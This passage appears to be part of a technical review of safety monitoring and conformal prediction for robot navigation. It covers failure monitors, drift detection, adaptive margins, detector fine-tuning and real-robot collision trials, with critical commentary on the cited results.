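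These percentages are averages over 32 ways of splitting the data, but the test included only nine failed and seven normal runs. The main failure was a dropped cable, and a person steered the robot remotely, so the result is weak evidence about obstacle detection. In one run, the uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data. According to the paper, a new background colour could also cause false alarms.

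Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents Sentinel, a pair of monitors for policies that plan several movements ahead. The first monitor compares the overlapping parts of successive plans. These parts disagree if, for example, the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The monitor adds up the disagreement during a run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

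The second monitor uses a vision-language model to check, from a video of the run, whether the robot is making progress. It can detect when a robot consistently does the wrong thing, which the first monitor often misses. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, each response took about 14 seconds, too slow to prevent a collision.

When a real robot had to push a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failed runs and raised one false alarm in ten successful ones. Agia set the threshold for Sentinel's first monitor at the 95th percentile of the scores from ten successful runs. With ten runs, the lowest false alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%, and the second monitor can add more false alarms.

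*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports similar results for a robot packing reels. In 40 real trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of them, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. Gradual failures are harder to detect. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a monitor for programs that follow an object through a video, and acknowledges that alarms may come late or not at all when tracking gets worse slowly.

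### Drift across many runs

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, introduced a way to detect gradual change from run to run:

1. After each run, the software pairs an image from that run with one from an earlier run, in random order.
2. A small neural network predicts which image is more recent.
3. The software keeps a number that starts at 1. It multiplies this number by about 1.46 after a correct prediction and by about 0.54 after a wrong one.
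4. If the number reaches 100, the software issues an alert. Otherwise, it retrains the network with the new image and continues.

If the runs are exchangeable, nothing in the images indicates which run is newer, so any network has a 50% chance of being right. The two factors average 1, so the number has no tendency to grow. By Doob's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however many runs there are.

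Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera. As day turned to night, their method issued an alert after 14 runs on average, compared with 37 and 161 for two versions of an earlier method. It detected the change in all 100 trials and raised two false alarms in 300 trials without a change. In a hardware test, a floating robot repeatedly docked at a visual target, and the researchers covered a little more of the target after each run. The alert came after run 21, and the robot first failed at run 30.

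With these settings, reaching 100 takes 13 runs even if every prediction is correct. A robot on its first visit to a home has completed no runs there, and Luo and colleagues state that the method is not meant for sudden events within a run. The method is better suited to a company with many robots, because each robot's run counts separately. If the company expands into a new country, the first few dozen homes could be enough to trigger an alert. But the alert would show only that the images had changed, not whether the margin was still large enough.

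### Few false alarms, but no promise about failures

Engineers usually set a monitor's threshold on normal runs alone, because failures are rare and varied. Conformal prediction then limits the rate of false alarms on new runs that are exchangeable with those normal runs, but it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will detect. For example, a program that raised an alarm in a random 5% of runs, without using camera data, would meet a 5% limit on false alarms but detect only 5% of failures.

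In one of Agia's simulations, two robots had to close a box. The unfamiliar runs used boxes of other sizes, which the policy still closed 41% of the time. For each score, Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 50 normal runs. Sentinel combines the plan comparison with the video check, which has no such threshold.

| Monitor | False alarms, familiar boxes (%) | False alarms, unfamiliar boxes (%) | Failures detected, unfamiliar boxes (%) |
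|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to images from normal runs | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Spread of the policy's possible movements | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 6 | 7 | 99 |
| Sentinel | 14 | 10 | 100 |

The second and third monitors had the same false alarm rate with familiar boxes, but one detected 28% of the failures with unfamiliar boxes and the other detected 99%. The similarity monitor had the fewest false alarms with familiar boxes, but it flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, including all the successful runs. A home robot with such a monitor might stop in every new room, even those it could cross safely.

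Missing a hazard is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) grouped a robot's collisions in a simulated office by cause, including thin protruding objects, blank walls, glass doors and misjudged narrow gaps. An image of a blank wall or an apparently open doorway may look familiar, so its unfamiliarity score could be low just before a collision.

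To guarantee a detection rate, engineers would have to calibrate on failed runs as well. Nine failed runs are enough in principle to guarantee that the monitor detects 90% of failures, on average over calibration sets. But future failures would have to be exchangeable with those nine, which is doubtful in a home where failures may have new causes. The resulting threshold might also be so low that the monitor would stop the robot constantly.

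Even a correct alarm doesn't fix errors in the map. Slowing down reduces the force of a collision, but on the Go1 a missed table leg stays marked as free floor even if the robot looks again. The software would have to check each reading before adding it to the map, or undo a suspect reading by returning the spots it marked as free to unknown.

### Adjusting the margin after each prediction

A monitor leaves the margin as it is. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that changes the margin in response to errors. Let ε be the target error rate and $\varepsilon_t$ the allowed error rate used to compute the margin at step t. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if that margin turned out to be too small and 0 if it was large enough. The next allowed rate is

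$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma\,(\varepsilon - \text{err}_t)$$

where γ is a step size chosen by the engineer. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.01, each success raises the allowed rate by 0.0015, and each miss lowers it by 0.0085. If the first prediction is a miss, the rate falls from 0.15 to 0.1415, and the margin moves from the 341st to the 345th of 400 calibration scores.

This rule controls the average error rate over a long period, and the proof is short:

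1. When $\varepsilon_t$ is below 0, the margin is infinite, so a miss is impossible and the rate must rise. When it is above 1, every prediction counts as a miss and the rate must fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Adding up T updates gives $\varepsilon_{T+1} = \varepsilon_1 + \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\varepsilon - \text{err}_t)$.
3. Rearranging this and using the limits from step 1 gives

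$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \varepsilon\right| \le \frac{\max(\varepsilon_1,\,1-\varepsilon_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

For 1,000 steps starting at $\varepsilon_1$ = 0.15, the right-hand side is 0.86/10, so the average error rate is within 0.086 of the target, between 6.4% and 23.6%. The same proof gives a tighter upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety. Since the allowed rate can't fall below −0.01, the average error rate can exceed the target by at most 0.16/10, so it is at most 16.6%. The proof doesn't depend on the rooms, the detector or the robot's path, so both bounds also hold under closed-loop shift.

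Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility, with a coverage target of 90%. With a fixed allowed rate, coverage over two-year windows sometimes moved far from the target, as it did for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage stayed close to 90%. They used a step size of 0.005. A larger step responds faster to a shift but makes the margin less stable.

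This instability is partly unavoidable. Even if a margin has the right size and misses 15% of independent readings, the error rate over 1,000 readings varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A rule that holds the average closer to the target than this must widen or shrink a correct margin to compensate for past luck. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) proved that engineers can require the gap between the average error rate and the target to shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ without making the accuracy of individual margins worse by more than a constant factor. Any faster rate makes coverage at individual steps less accurate, even when there is no shift. The adaptive method has this problem because, with a constant step size, the bound above shrinks as $1/T$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$.

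### Switching to a more cautious policy

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, used a similar rule to decide how a robot should behave. Their version updates the margin directly, with a step size η measured in the same units as the margin:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \varepsilon)$$

In a simulated motorway test, a car had a fast policy and a cautious one. A network predicted how dangerously close other vehicles would come, and the car used the cautious policy whenever this prediction plus the margin exceeded a threshold. The researchers trained the networks at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, then let the car drive at up to 40 m/s. With the fast policy alone, the car drove for 19.4 seconds on average before it crashed or reached the 40-second limit. Switching between policies raised this to 37.8 seconds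 but lowered the average speed from 35.1 to 23.9 m/s. At the same level of safety, this method allowed higher speeds than the other ways of estimating uncertainty that the researchers tried.

Huang and colleagues also trained a policy that received the margin as an input and could learn when to slow down. It lasted only 25.0 seconds. They suspect that the margin was nearly always small during training, so the policy never learned what to do when the margin was large.

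The researchers then tested the switching method on a Go1, the same kind of robot as in the chair experiments. A network predicted the risk that the camera software was about to lose track of the robot's position, and the robot slowed down when that risk plus the margin was high. They ran three routes three times each, under both familiar and unfamiliar speed settings. The robot followed its routes more accurately with the margin than with the prediction alone, but usually took slightly longer.

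The theoretical guarantee requires a cautious policy that makes few errors if the robot keeps using it. Slowing down meets this condition when speed causes the errors, as it can with position tracking, but it doesn't help a depth camera detect a glass door.

### Finding out the truth in time

Adaptive methods need feedback on whether each prediction was right. On the Go1, the tracking software reported its own failures, so this feedback came a fraction of a second later. Predictions about moving people are also easy to check, because a robot that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can compare the prediction with the position it observes a second later. *CoCoNav* (2026) and *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) both use such errors to adjust their safety distances.

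A robot that misses a chair leg has no such check, because its next reading comes from the same detector and may contain the same error. A collision may be the only thing that reveals the miss. If the software counted every reading without a collision as a success, each unnoticed miss would raise the allowed error rate by 0.0015 instead of lowering it by 0.0085, and the margin would shrink as errors accumulated on the map.

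A person could label some of the readings. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online conformal prediction to robots that receive expert labels only occasionally. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies programs that must request each label. These methods would need someone in the home who could tell whether the robot's boxes covered every obstacle.

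Delayed feedback also weakens the guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay of τ steps splits the updates into τ separate sequences, each receiving feedback only once every τ steps. If a robot takes two readings per second and learns the correct answer ten seconds later, 1,000 readings form 20 sequences of 50. The earlier bound, applied to each sequence, would allow the average error to exceed the target by up to 32 percentage points instead of 1.6.

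*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) adds that the adjustment can overshoot because the software makes several more predictions before it learns the effect of the last change. In simulations, El Halabi and Brandt found that the harm from a delay often depends on how long past errors stay informative. By that measure, a ten-second delay may be acceptable in a large hall, but if a robot crosses a small room in ten seconds, the feedback arrives after it has left.

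### A cluster of errors in a new room

Even with immediate answers, a robot can make many errors in a row and still have a good long-run average. Suppose a robot with the same settings takes 300 readings in an almost empty room, where even a small margin covers everything. Its allowed error rate rises from 0.15 to 0.60, and its margin shrinks to the 161st of the 400 scores. The robot then enters a cluttered room, where the margin must be at least the 381st score. It misses on the next 65 readings, or for about half a minute at two readings per second. The error rate over all 365 readings is 17.8%, not far above the target, but all the errors occurred during that half-minute.

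If the new room needs a margin larger than every calibration score, the rule doesn't settle. Starting from an allowed miss rate of 0.15, the margin becomes infinite after 18 misses in a row, and the robot has to stop. Each reading with an infinite margin counts as a success, so after four more readings the margin is finite again, but it is still too small.

A larger step size would shorten the first cluster. With a step size of one tenth of the largest possible score, Huang and colleagues' bound lets the error rate in any window of W consecutive steps exceed the target by up to 11/W. That is 11 percentage points for 100 steps, but 110 for ten steps, which is no limit. Gibbs and Candès's later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), adapts to the size of the shift and bounds coverage over shorter periods. However, *Interaction-aware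 Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) argues that adaptive methods need a long warm-up with real people before their guarantee is meaningful, which is impractical for a robot in a crowd.

Engineers could reset the allowed error rate to 0.15 whenever the robot passes through a doorway, so that an easy room doesn't shrink the margin for the next one. But the long-run bound would no longer apply, and the margin's reliability for the first readings in each room would again depend on how well the original calibration rooms represented that room.

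## Improving the perception model and then recalibrating

Engineers can change the perception model so that its errors become smaller and vary less from room to room, whereas adjusting the margin leaves those errors unchanged. If a detector needed a margin of about 0.5 m in hotels, offices and homes, a margin calibrated in one of them would also work in the others.

Reducing the detector's errors only in the type of room used for calibration can make the robot less safe elsewhere. Suppose a margin of 0.75 m covers 85% of hotel rooms and 70% of offices. An engineer trains the detector further on hotel rooms, recalibrates in other hotel rooms and gets a margin of 0.4 m. If the detector's errors in offices stay the same, the narrower margin might cover only 45% of offices.

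### Training in more places

Extra training data helps most when it comes from new places. Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, measured this with small pavement robots that members of the public had steered over the internet as a game. They kept 4,565 hours of recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries, trained 21 control policies on different parts of this data, and tested each policy on routes in four countries. Each doubling of the number of training locations reduced failures by about 15%, while more hours from the same locations made almost no difference.

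At that rate, halving the failures would take about 21 times as many locations. But varied training data can help more than local data. A policy trained on the large collection needed 0.86 human interventions per 100 m in places it had never encountered, while policies trained only on 25 hours of data from each test location needed 1.86.

Household robots show a similar pattern. *π0.5* (2025) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers trained versions of it on data from 3 to 104 locations, with the same number of training examples for each. They tested these versions on tasks such as making a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms. Both of these versions also learned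 from other robots and from web data. Without that additional data, performance was much worse, even with training data from the test rooms.

In *RoboCasa365* (2026), success in ten unseen simulated kitchens rose as the number of training kitchens grew from 5 to 25 to 2,500. *LightNav-0* (2026), which presents a navigation model, found that gains from more data levelled off, while gains from more environments were more sustained. *Image2Sim* (2026) raised success at following navigation instructions from 46.1% to 66.3% by generating up to ten million training samples, but it increased scenes and samples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

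These studies measure completed tasks, whereas q depends on the worst perception error in each room. They make it plausible that varied training would help a margin carry over to unfamiliar rooms, but they don't show how much.

### Fine-tuning on labelled rooms

An engineer with access to the new rooms can label data from some of them and continue training the model on it. Zhao and colleagues did this with VoteNet after training it on a different dataset. The table gives mAP on the new dataset for this method and for two that need less labelling. One gives the model only the average size of each kind of object, and the other, mean teacher, uses unlabelled scenes.

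| Trained on | Tested on | Unadapted | 10 labelled scenes | 100 labelled scenes | Average sizes | Mean teacher | Trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-OD | ScanNet | 18.9 | 17.5 | 33.9 | 18.9 | 20.4 | 46.3 |
| 3D-Front | ScanNet | 12.6 | 14.1 | 25.8 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 48.1 |
| 3D-Front | SUN RGB-D | 9.9 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 45.5 |
| ScanNet | SUN RGB-D | 23.6 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 45.7 |
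| ProcFront | 3D-Front | 30.4 | 32.6 | 37.0 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 79.5 |
| ProcTHOR-OD | ProcFront | 25.9 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 27.4 | 54.7 |

A hundred labelled scenes closed more than half the gap between ProcTHOR-OD and ScanNet, but less than 5% of that between ScanNet and SUN RGB-D. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. A ScanNet room contains about 19 labelled objects and a SUN RGB-D image only five or six, so 100 ScanNet rooms provide far more examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because ProcFront rooms contain even more objects and the gain there was only 3.3 points.

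Using ten scenes changed the score by between −1.4 and +2.1 points. The paper's text reports a slight improvement in every comparison, but its table shows a loss from ProcTHOR-OD to ScanNet. The paper gives only one figure per setting, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. On SUN RGB-D, giving a ScanNet-trained detector the average object sizes worked slightly better than giving it 100 labelled scenes. An engineer could estimate such sizes from a furniture catalogue.

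For a robot that needs a margin, fine-tuning can also target the errors that matter most. The usual training loss is based on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, which is 0.5 both for a box that covers only half of a chair and for one that contains the whole chair but is twice its size. The small box is much more dangerous. Dixit and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the Go1's detector with a different loss:

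$$L = w_1\left(1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}\right) + w_2\left(1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}\right) + w_3\left(1-\frac{|A\cup B|}{|C|}\right)$$

Here A is the true box, B is the predicted box and C is the smallest convex shape that contains both. The first term is the share of the chair outside the predicted box, and the second is the share of the predicted box that contains no chair. The third term gives training a direction in which to move a box that doesn't touch the chair. With a larger weight on the first term, the box that cuts the chair in half has a higher loss than the oversized one. Fine-tuning on 100 additional simulated rooms lowered the margin from 0.75 m to 0.65 m.

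### Adapting without labels

A robot can collect unlabelled images in any room it enters. Mean-teacher training uses the detector's own predictions as labels:

1. The software makes two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student.
2. The teacher predicts boxes in an unlabelled image, and the software keeps only the confident ones.
3. The student trains to predict the same boxes from a more heavily altered version of the image.
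4. The software moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's and repeats the process.

This added 0.5 to 2.5 points of mAP for Zhao and colleagues. They also added noise to the synthetic training scans and removed points that a real camera couldn't have recorded. That raised mAP by 4.1 points when they trained on 3D-Front and tested on ScanNet, but lowered it by 2.3 points when they trained on ProcFront and tested on 3D-Front, where the test scans were clean.

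Mean-teacher training has a weakness when used for obstacle avoidance. If the teacher never draws a box around a drying rack, the student may learn that drying racks are background.

*Embodied Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Shi, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) adapts an open-vocabulary detector to one room at a time. The method links boxes around the same object across successive images and averages their label scores, so a single bad view has less influence. It also trains the detector to produce similar internal features for different views of the same object.

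Tests of the adaptation method used eight simulated rooms, each with five combinations of layout and lighting. The detector's average precision, with a required overlap of 0.5, rose from 31.8 to 39.8 in the layout used for adaptation. It was 38.2 after the room was rearranged, with no further training. Ordinary mean-teacher training reached 36.7 in the layout used for adaptation and 36.0 in the rearranged room.

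Results in three scanned real environments were less consistent. Mean-teacher training raised the score from 22.9 to 33.1 in one of them but lowered it from 20.3 to 18.4 in another. Three other existing methods also made the detector worse there, while the researchers' own method raised the score to 22.6. Without labels from a robot's new room, we couldn't tell which of these environments the room resembled, so we wouldn't know whether adaptation had helped.

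Shi and colleagues also tested a real robot in a dimly lit laboratory. After adaptation, chair detections rose from 54 to 117, out of 120 chair appearances in the images. Table detections rose only from 37 to 51, out of 220 appearances. The detector still missed at least three-quarters of the table appearances, and a margin can't make up for a missed table unless another box is nearby.

### Features and sensors less tied to appearance

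A network trained in one building may rely on the colour of that building's floor to find free space. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by using lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, only during training. Researchers call such a sensor "privileged" because the deployed robot doesn't have it.

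1. In a simulator, they replayed the same routes through warehouse scenes with identical geometry but different appearances.
2. An image encoder learned to give similar outputs for the same position in differently coloured scenes, and different outputs for other positions.
3. Where lidar readings from two positions were similar, the training pushed their outputs apart less strongly.
4. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a navigation policy on top of it in a single new scene, a photo studio.

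The finished policy used a colour camera, the robot's speed and the direction and distance of the goal. The researchers tested it in four indoor and three outdoor scenes that neither stage of training had included. The table shows results for this policy and some of the 11 alternatives, averaged over five training runs. SimCLR is a standard method that learns from altered copies of each image. CLIP and DINOv2 are large general-purpose image models.

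| Image encoder | Success in the training scene (%) | Floor and background recoloured (%) | Unseen scenes, plain floor (%) | Unseen scenes, textured floor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar-guided | 83.8 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 49.4 |
| SimCLR, trained on the same dataset | 82.2 | 39.4 | 51.1 | 45.7 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 87.2 | 52.0 | 24.1 | 6.9 |
| DINOv2 | 82.0 | 42.8 | 37.4 | 15.2 |
| Masked autoencoder, tuned on the same dataset | 90.8 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |

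Success in the training scene was a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Recolouring the floor and background lowered the lidar-guided policy's success rate by about one percentage point. Of the eleven alternatives, eight dropped by 31 to 56 points and the other three almost never reached the goal. (The paper's text gives the range as 35% to 55%, which doesn't match its table.) On textured floors, the lidar-guided policy's lead over SimCLR was small compared with the variation between training runs.

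Most of the improvement may come from training the encoder and policy in different scenes rather than from the lidar guidance. Without the guidance, average success in the unseen scenes was 50.2% when the encoder and policy trained in the same scenes and 59.9% when they trained in different ones. Adding the guidance raised the 59.9% to 63.6%.

Training the policy in several scenes instead of one lowered its success rate from 63.6% to 54.3%, which seems to contradict the studies of training diversity. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy learning to depend on plain floors, which all the extra scenes had. More training scenes may not help if they all share a feature that the new rooms lack.

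In only ten trials on a real robot, the policy succeeded in 60% of the indoor trials and 40% of the outdoor ones. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle it hadn't encountered, such as a low kerb.

This policy turns images directly into movements, so it has no boxes to enlarge and its success rates can't be converted into a margin. The Go1's detector uses only depth points, so it already ignores colour. Adding depth can help detectors that start from colour images a lot, because in a single photograph a small chair nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the *WildDet3D* detector to work with or without a depth image. On varied photographs, exact depth raised its average precision from 22.6 to 41.6. A real camera's depth is less accurate, especially around glass.

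Combining sensors doesn't automatically help with unfamiliar objects. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* reports that simply joining image and point-cloud features improves detection of known categories but doesn't work when the detector must also find unknown ones. Finding unknown objects depends heavily on shape, so the paper's detector, OP3Det, can give the point cloud more weight.

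### Why every change requires a new margin

A room's score depends on the model as well as the room, so fine-tuning may change all 400 scores. The old q was calculated for the previous model, and the margin it gives may now be too wide or too narrow. Suppose fine-tuning makes most boxes more accurate but causes the detector to miss bar stools, which stand far from any other box in 20% of rooms. The detector's mAP may rise, but the old margin now fails in at least 20% of rooms. Changing the confidence threshold or compressing the network for a smaller processor can also change the scores and make the old margin unreliable.

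If the engineer kept the depth scans and ground truth from the calibration rooms, they can recalibrate without new labels by running the new model on the same scans to get new scores. This is valid as long as those rooms weren't used to train the new model or to choose it over others.

Calibrating a detector that adapts to each home takes more care, because the model in the new home differs from the one the engineer calibrated. One solution is to treat the adaptation as part of the model. In each calibration home, the engineer starts from the same original detector, adapts it to unlabelled images from that home, and only then computes the score. If the robot follows the same procedure in a new home, the scores are exchangeable as long as the homes are. This procedure takes 400 adaptation runs, and it doesn't cover a detector that carries what it learned in one home into the next.

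### Dividing the labelled rooms

Rooms used for fine-tuning can't also be used to set the margin. In an extreme case, the detector memorises the position of every chair in the 400 rooms. All its scores there are zero, so q is zero, although its errors in a new room may be as large as before. The new room's score is then likely to rank above all the others, which violates exchangeability.

An engineer with a fixed number of labelled rooms therefore has to divide them. Dixit and colleagues compared three ways of dividing 400 simulated rooms, again allowing a failure rate of 0.15 with 99% confidence. The third column comes from the earlier binomial calculation for 400 rooms.

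| Rooms for tuning | Rooms for calibration | Score that sets the margin | Margin (m) | Goal reached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 270th | 0.68 | 89 |
| 200 | 200 | 182nd | 0.64 | 94 |
| 300 | 100 | 94th | 0.93 | 76 |

The margin can leave 10% of the scores above it with 300 calibration rooms, but only 6% with 100. The smaller calibration set therefore puts the margin further into the upper tail of the scores, where a few badly perceived rooms determine its size. In this test, the larger margin outweighed any benefit from the extra tuning, and the wider boxes blocked more paths. No collisions occurred with any of the three splits, and misdetections occurred in 1% or 2% of rooms.

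The even split did best. If each figure comes from 100 test rooms, as in the paper's main simulations, its lead over the first split could be chance, but the drop to 76% is too large to be. All the rooms came from one simulator, so the test shows how to divide rooms that resemble those where the robot will operate, but not whether tuning helps a margin carry over to a different building.

Choosing between tuning and calibration is harder when labelled rooms are scarce. If an engineer labels 100 rooms in a new building and tunes on 60 of them, the remaining 40 can give a finite margin with 99% confidence only if the margin equals the largest of their scores. A single missed chair could then make the margin too wide to use. With only ten labelled rooms, it is probably better to calibrate on all of them. Tuning on ten scenes hardly improved VoteNet, but the largest of ten calibration scores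 gives a margin that covers a new room from the same building with an average probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%.

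## Testing whether a calibration carries over to new rooms

The only direct way to find out whether a margin still works in unfamiliar rooms is to measure its failures there. Few researchers have done this with a robot that navigates indoors. Mei and colleagues came closest to a full test in their trials on the physical Go1, which used a margin calibrated entirely in simulation.

### The Go1 in a real room

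The robot had 60 seconds to cross a real 8 m by 8 m room at an average speed of 0.4 m/s. The researchers arranged chairs in 30 layouts and ran the robot twice in each, once with the worst-case margin of 0.73 m and once with the averaged margin of 0.02 m. A motion-capture system recorded the chairs' actual positions, so the researchers could check the robot's map as well as count collisions.

They then raised the robot's speed to 1.5 m/s and tested both margins in 15 new layouts of six chairs. Recording the chairs' positions would have slowed the robot down, so they report only collisions and goals reached for these runs.

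| Speed | Margin | Runs | Runs with a collision | 95% interval for the collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | Worst-case | 30 | 3 (10%) | 2–27% |
| 0.4 m/s | Averaged | 30 | 15 (50%) | 31–69% |
| 1.5 m/s | Worst-case | 15 | 3 (20%) | 4–48% |
| 1.5 m/s | Averaged | 15 | 10 (67%) | 38–88% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the range of true collision rates compatible with each count if the layouts are independent draws. For the first row, the true share of safe runs could be between about 73% and 98%.

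The worst-case margin was clearly safer than the averaged one. If the two were equally safe, a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time at 0.4 m/s and about 2.5% of the time at 1.5 m/s.

The trials are much weaker evidence that the collision rate is below the 15% limit. Even if the true rate at 0.4 m/s were 20%, there would be a 12% chance of three or fewer collisions in 30 runs. The observed 20% rate at the higher speed doesn't show that the margin failed either, because a true rate of 15% would produce three or more collisions in 15 runs about 40% of the time. The observed rate doubled at the higher speed, but that could also be chance.

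Avoiding collisions left some of the faster robot's runs unfinished. With the worst-case margin, it reached the goal in eight of 15 runs, so in at least four of the others it neither collided nor arrived. With the averaged margin, it reached the goal in five.

Not every collision seems to have come from a perception error. The averaged margin led to a misdetection in every run at 0.4 m/s. The paper's abstract reports that the worst-case margin reduced misdetections by 93.3%, which implies a misdetection in two of 30 runs. But three runs ended in a collision, so at least one collision probably happened with a correct map. An error in the robot's estimate of its own position or a body movement that the planner's model didn't predict could cause this, and calibrating the perception model doesn't protect against either.

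### How far the rooms differed

The theorem doesn't cover the real test rooms, which were more crowded than the simulated calibration rooms and had unfamiliar chairs. The low number of failures in them is therefore evidence that the margin can carry over to rooms outside the theorem's guarantee.

It is hard to tell how much more difficult the extra chairs made the task. In simulation, the worst-case margin led to misdetections in at most 7% of rooms. If every chair carried the same independent risk, doubling the average number of chairs from three to six would raise that limit to about 13.5%. Two misdetections in 30 runs are compatible with both figures, so there were too few runs to detect even a doubling of the risk.

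Other conditions stayed the same. Every obstacle was a chair, the room was the same size as the simulated ones, and the detector used only depth points, so the results provide no evidence about glass doors, drying racks or long corridors. The faster trials used only three of the eight new chairs.

The layouts also seem to have shared one laboratory, with the same floor, walls and lighting. That gives 30 test cases for how the margin performs with other arrangements of chairs in that laboratory, but only one for how it performs in other real rooms.

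### A guarantee for a single chair

Mei and colleagues also simulated a different kind of room, placing one chair at random on the straight line between the robot's start and its goal in each of 100 rooms. The comparison methods missed the 85% safety target in these rooms, while Mei and colleagues describe their own method as "still statistically guaranteed to be safe".

The theorem doesn't provide that guarantee unless the researchers recalibrated in rooms of the new kind. Neither the 2025 paper nor the earlier version by Dixit and colleagues reports that they did, and both describe the new rooms as coming from a different distribution. Suppose a fifth of the original calibration rooms held a single chair. A margin that fails in 15% of all rooms could then fail in 75% of the single-chair rooms and still meet its guarantee. Rooms with the only chair directly in the robot's way would be rarer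 still, so the guarantee limits failures in them even less.

The old margin may well be large enough, since the detector has fewer chances to make a large error with one chair than with five. But if the detector misses the only chair, there may be no other box nearby to cover it. Only the measured result can settle this, and it applies to that simulator.

The test illustrates why collision counts depend on the layout. A misdetection is much more likely to lead to a collision when a chair is in the robot's direct path, so the same perception errors would appear far more dangerous in that layout.

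### Recent tests in other scenes

Several newer methods use conformal prediction for navigation, though most calibrate something other than a distance around obstacles. In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot searches a home for an object such as a bed. A vision-language model scores each possible movement, and a calibrated threshold removes the lowest-scoring ones. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to choose a different clearance for each point on a path, then calibrates the network's output. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a set of possible labels for each part of a map, so that a robot can keep further from a person than from a sofa. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* also calibrates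 sets of labels, but outdoors.

| Method | Calibration data | Test scenes | Target coverage (%) | Measured coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 500 simulated searches | 400 simulated searches from two collections of homes | 70 | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues, real robot | 500 simulated searches | 24 searches in two real apartments | 55 | Not reported |
| Kumar and colleagues | Separate data, apparently from the five test maps | Five maps, including offices and a shopping mall | 90 | About 90, during training |
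| Wang and colleagues | Labels collected during the test | 30 runs in two real indoor scenes | 90 | 90.7 |
| *Conformalized Semantic Maps* | 50 simulated outdoor scenes | 61 new scenes from the same simulator | 95, 90 and 85 | 93.4, 90.2 and 86.9 |

The outdoor test in the last row confirms that the theorem works when its conditions hold. All the scenes came from one simulator, and the measured coverage was within two percentage points of each target. Label sets built from the map's uncalibrated probabilities had coverage of only 58%, 42% and 35%. But each scene contained one car, one truck, one person and nine trees, so the test doesn't measure the effect of changing the mix of objects.

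CPNAV comes closer to testing transfer, because its real apartments differed from the simulated homes used for calibration. It guarantees that the threshold won't remove any movement on the best known route to the object. Checking this would require counting how often the threshold kept every movement on that route, but the paper reports only how often the robot found the object. In the real apartments, the robot succeeded in 83.3% of searches, compared with 66.7% without calibration. If each figure comes from 24 searches, the difference is four searches and could easily be due to chance.

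Both success rates are above the 55% target, so exceeding it is not evidence that the calibration carried over. The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee depends on exchangeability between the simulated homes and the real apartments. They consider the two similar enough because both have a standard residential layout.

CPNAV also suggests that a calibration may not carry over from one robot to another. In simulation, lowering the camera from 0.9 m to 0.45 m reduced the success rate from 86.0% to 67.0%. Narrowing the camera's field of view from 131 to 69 degrees reduced the success rate to 40.0%. The researchers calibrated again for their real robot, whose camera had a narrower view than the simulated one.

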